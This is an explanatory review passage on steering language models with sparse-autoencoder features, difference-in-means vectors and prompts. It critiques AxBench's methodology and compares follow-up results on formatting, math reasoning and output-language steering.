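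$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a reference share, the same for every tag. Jørgensen and Hansen set $\pi_0$ to 0.001, which gives the F1 score the feature would have if one post in a thousand had the tag.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". Then $w$ is about 10, and two thresholds for the same feature might compare as follows:

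| Threshold | Tagged posts found | Other posts flagged | Ordinary F1 | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| High | 50 of 100 | 2 of 9,900 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The calibrated score strongly favours the high threshold, which finds fewer posts but raises hardly any false alarms. Jørgensen and Hansen think this threshold suits Stack Exchange because users often leave out tags for side topics. For example, a feature for Europe may correctly activate on a post about PhD applications that mentions Europe in passing but lacks the tag. With the high threshold, they match features only to a post's main subject.

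They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs. In the steering test, they clamp each feature at layer 17 or 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and use the AxBench ratings. They developed the method on layer 32 alone, so layer 17 tests whether it works at another layer.

With the tags from several forums, the features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting the model with the same tags scored higher.

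### What the higher scores mean

Two control experiments support the claim that the choice of features caused the improvement. In the first, Jørgensen and Hansen ran the same test on 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels. The scores were about as low as in AxBench, so an easier test alone does not explain the improvement. In the second, they used the original Neuronpedia labels to score the features their method had selected. These features still steered better than random ones, so the method evidently finds features that steer well, in addition to giving them better labels.

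The calibrated score seems less important, since ordinary F1 could also perform well once the researchers required at least 50 posts per tag. Dropping the output score also made only a modest difference.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. They took its score from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on AxBench's concepts. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on those concepts, possibly because the model understands simple labels better. For example, "dinosaur" is a much easier request than AxBench's "statements about the nature and condition of entities". LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags for the same reason.

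The selection also makes the task easier. AxBench tests methods on 500 randomly drawn concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen test the 50 pairs that scored best on their measures. This is a reasonable way to show that an SAE contains features that steer well, but those pairs may not include the concept a user needs. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public SAEs for that model.

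Features and prompts can be compared more directly, because both used the same tags and instructions. The features scored almost as high as prompting for presence of the concept but lower overall, so most of the remaining gap must come from relevance and fluency. Steering with a good feature brings in the concept almost as reliably as asking for it, but does more harm to the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage and consider it less useful in production than in research.

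They also suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers trained the model to follow instructions. This matters if the aim is to learn how a model represents concepts, since a successful prompt does not show which feature produced the behaviour. But the training is a good reason to use a prompt for someone who only wants the behaviour.

### How AxBench chose the strength

Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used a single strength for all features, whereas they themselves chose one for each feature. But according to the AxBench paper, Wu and colleagues selected the strength separately for each method and concept. They tried 14 factors between 0.2 and 5, each multiplied by a maximum activation, picked the one with the best overall score on five instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

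AxBench used a single constant factor only in preliminary tests on ten concepts, which served to choose the learning rate and other training settings for methods that only steer. The paper acknowledges that this may have lowered those methods' scores. SAE features were not affected because they need no such training.

The two procedures differ in how much data they use to choose the strength. Jørgensen and Hansen generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, then repeatedly chose the best strength using three quarters of the answers and tested it on the rest. AxBench uses five answers per strength to make the choice. One perfect answer among five adds 0.4 to their average, more than twice the average SAE score, so chance can easily determine which strength is chosen. This noise lowers the final score, but probably only slightly, because random features scored about the same under both procedures.

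The type of edit does not explain the improvement either. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped their features, but in AxBench clamping did worse than addition, with an average score of 0.088 compared with 0.165.

The search over strengths allowed each steering vector 14 attempts at every concept, while the prompting baseline had one prompt and one scored answer per instruction. This difference favored steering, so unequal tuning cannot explain why prompting won.

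### A strength that fades

Xie compared single SAE features with difference-in-means vectors on tasks that a program can check, without asking a language model to judge. The tasks covered formatting instructions and mathematics. For mathematics, Xie replaced constant steering, which had made the model repeat a single word, with a strength that declines with the number of tokens $t$ already written:

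$$a_t = a_0\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}.$$

Here $a_0$ is the initial strength, $\omega$ sets how soon it declines, and $k$ sets how steeply. A $k$ of zero gives constant steering. In tests of different values of $k$, Xie used $a_0=400$ and $\omega=0.5$, which gives these strengths:

| | First token | Second | Third | Fifth | Ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=0$ | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
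| $k=1$ | 400 | 267 | 200 | 133 | 80 |
| $k=3$ | 400 | 119 | 50 | 15 | 3.2 |
| $k=4$ | 400 | 79 | 25 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

Setting $k$ to 3 or 4 worked best, while 1 and 2 gave lower accuracy. With $k=3$, the strength falls to an eighth by the third token and below 1% by the ninth, so in practice the method is close to Prefix Steering.

### Formatting instructions

For the formatting tests, Xie used the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and prompts from IFEval, a benchmark in which a program can check whether the model followed each instruction. Xie tested whether the vectors could make the model write in JSON, all lowercase or all capitals without being told to. To select features, Xie listed those most active at the last token of prompts with the formatting instruction, then removed any that were also among the most active without it.

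| | Written instruction | Difference in means | Best SAE feature reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | – | 97.56% | 43.90% |
| Lowercase | 80.00% | 95.56% | 92.22% |
| Capitals | 70.11% | 65.52% | 81.61% |

The difference-in-means vector was far better for JSON than the features were. Adding the word "JSON" to the end of the prompt gave 67.07%, which also beat every feature. Two other features related to JSON reached 25.61% and 0%, so a relevant label did not guarantee success.

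The two methods nearly tie on lowercase. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 90 prompts, about a fifth of the 454 that Xie lists, which would mean the methods differ by three answers. By the same calculation, the SAE feature leads by 14 answers out of 87 on capitals, and the fixed vector leads by 44 out of 82 on JSON. Xie ran each test once.

The labels of the successful features have little to do with the formats they produce. The best lowercase feature has a label about punctuation, and another that did nearly as well has a label about audio production. The feature for capitals has a label about the rules in user agreements, so a researcher who searched the labels for "capital letters" would not have found it. Xie's method of selecting features also failed for instructions to include a certain word, because nearly the same features were active with and without the instruction.

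For both letter cases, at least one steering method beat the written instruction, unlike in AxBench. But the tasks differ, because writing in lowercase means repeating one simple choice at every token, and a constant vector can push towards it each time. Checking only the format with a program also avoids the errors of a language-model judge. However, the program would accept lowercase nonsense, so the results measure control over letter case but not damage to the answer.

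### Mathematical reasoning

For mathematics, Xie steered the Gemma 2 base models, which have no instruction tuning, towards step-by-step reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic word problems. An answer counts as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the text. The rows for opening words show accuracy when Xie supplied the word that each vector tended to produce, without steering.

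| | 2B, GSM8K | 2B, SVAMP | 9B, GSM8K | 9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 39.7% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| Written instruction | 11.4% | 34.6% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
| Difference in means | 13.0% | 42.2% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Opening word "If" (2B) or "First" (9B) | 16.4% | 42.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| SAE feature | 18.9% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| Opening word "Since" (2B) or "to" (9B) | 18.4% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
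| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 48.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

Xie also used two other sets of word problems. Across the four sets and two models, the SAE feature beat the difference-in-means vector in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was GSM8K with the larger model. The same method wins each comparison when only the last number in the text is counted as the answer.

Each vector did about as well as the opening word it produced did on its own. The SAE feature in the smaller model scored within about one percentage point of "Since", and the difference-in-means vector in the larger model scored within about one and a half points of "First". These tests therefore mostly compare the opening words the vectors produced. Strong steering that fades at once worked so well because it could set the first word and then let the model continue. Eight worked examples in the prompt beat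 both kinds of steering in every test.

In the formatting tests, Xie kept the steering strength constant for both methods. For the mathematics tests, Xie presents fading strength as a remedy for constant SAE steering but does not say which schedule the difference-in-means vector followed. If that vector's strength stayed constant, the results reflect differences in both direction and timing.

The SAE features also benefited from more tuning. With the larger model, the 52.16% on GSM8K comes from $k=3$ and the 70.80% on SVAMP from $k=4$, the exponents that worked best for each data set. Xie had also found that the feature most active on worked solutions steered less well than the one in the table. A fair test would try the same exponents for the difference-in-means vector and choose all settings on questions not used for scoring.

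### Mistakes by the judge

An AxBench score is zero if any of its ratings is zero, so mistakes at the bottom of the scale matter most. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that clearly contained the concept but received a zero for it. When they steered with a feature for ornithology, the model wrote a biography of Walt Disney as a small bird that grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it 0 for the concept and 1 on each of the other ratings. A 2 for the concept would have raised the overall score from 0 to 1.2.

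Such errors could lower the scores for SAE steering more than those for prompting. A prompt usually names the concept, and the model is likely to repeat that name. A feature may produce related words instead. For example, a feature for training made the model write "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, again and again. The judge gave that answer a zero for the concept too, although the answer would have failed on fluency anyway.

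Jørgensen and Hansen also asked Danish bachelor's students to rate some answers. The students gave somewhat higher ratings than GPT-4o mini on some scales, but the trial was small and showed no clear bias toward any method.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write the training examples and to rate the answers. If it tends to write about a concept in a particular way and gives higher ratings to text that does the same, methods that learn from its examples will have an advantage over SAE features, which are learned from ordinary text. This would help ReFT-r1, LoRA and difference in means, and probably prompting as well if GPT-4o mini also wrote the prompts. Ratings from an unrelated model or from people would show how large the effect is.

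The ratings also do not account for whether an answer is true. The judge scores relevance only by topic, not by how informative the answer is, so a fluent answer with false claims can receive full marks. AxBench does not measure the losses in accuracy that O'Brien and colleagues and others found with feature steering, and it may understate the downsides of all methods that edit activations.

### Concepts taken from SAE labels

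Taking the concepts from SAE labels helps the SAE because each concept is guaranteed to have a feature in the dictionary. A user's own concept might not have one, since SAEs trained with different seeds differ in the features they learn. But it also hurts the SAE, because a label can be wrong or describe only what activates the feature, not how the feature changes the output. The other methods learn to produce whatever the label describes, while SAE steering has to use the feature attached to that label.

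AxBench therefore tests a dictionary together with its labels, which is a fair test of what someone would get by searching Neuronpedia for a concept and steering with the result. The results of Jørgensen and Hansen and of Arad and colleagues suggest that an SAE at its best could do considerably better than this test shows.

A mismatch between the SAE and the model is a less likely explanation for the low scores. For the smaller model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma because none existed for the instruction-tuned version. But features scored about the same in the larger model, where the SAEs matched.

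### What counts as equal strength

AxBench compares each method at its own best strength. Researchers can also compare methods at the same strength, but the result can depend on what they hold equal. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on grammar. The researchers took the activations of a few SAE features from a sentence with a plural subject, put them into a matching sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the model now preferred "are" to "is".

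The readings can come from the SAE's encoder or from a direct fit of the same features to the activation. The two methods give slightly different edits, which the researchers compared at equal strength on 304 inputs in Llama 3.1 8B. The encoder's edit switched the model's preferred word on 175 of them. When both edits had the same total length, the direct fit's edit failed to switch the word on 11 of those 175 inputs but switched it on one other. When the researchers instead scaled the direct fit's edit to change the next-token probabilities as much as the encoder's did, measured by KL divergence, both edits switched the word on the same inputs.

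Neither rule was always better. In a small test with "himself" and "herself", the edits agreed most closely when their lengths matched separately at each token. In the paper's earlier tests, the differences between the rules were small compared with the effect of the edits, so the choice of rule matters mainly when two methods are nearly tied. Matching the change in probabilities requires running the model on the input being evaluated, so Zhang and colleagues offer it as a diagnostic, not as a way to set the strength in practice.

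### Steering the output language

A 2026 benchmark gives a different ranking of prompts and fixed vectors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, reports results by Gurgurov and colleagues on making Llama 3.1 8B answer in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is.

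| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, on the residual stream | 84.5 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, on SAE features | 42.3 |

In this test, a fixed vector beats a prompt by about 17 points. Output language, like letter case, affects every word of the answer but does not change its subject. AxBench's concepts, by contrast, are often unrelated to the user's request, so the model must find a sensible way to mention them, which is easier with an instruction in the prompt. Prompting's advantage in AxBench may therefore not extend to properties such as language or format.

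The SAE version scored half as much as the ordinary difference-in-means vector, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the SAE. SAEs were available for only five layers, and the SAE version used layer 25 while the ordinary vector used layer 20. Both used a strength of 5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that the result supports one complete procedure over another but does not show whether reconstruction errors, the dictionary's coverage of languages or something else caused the difference.

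### Small and older models

Gurgurov and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen, and Wu and colleagues all used Gemma 2 or Llama 3.1, which came out in 2024. Wu and colleagues chose Gemma 2 because public SAEs already existed for it, and training new ones for a large model is expensive. The three groups' results provide little direct evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

AxBench does offer a hint about scale. These are the average steering scores for each model:

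| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting improved by half in the larger model, while the vectors stayed about the same or got slightly worse. A model that follows instructions better gains more from a prompt but doesn't necessarily respond better to an added vector. If this pattern continued, prompting would lead by even more in current models. But two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and better training can also improve vectors, as the prompt-only vectors of Bao and colleagues show.
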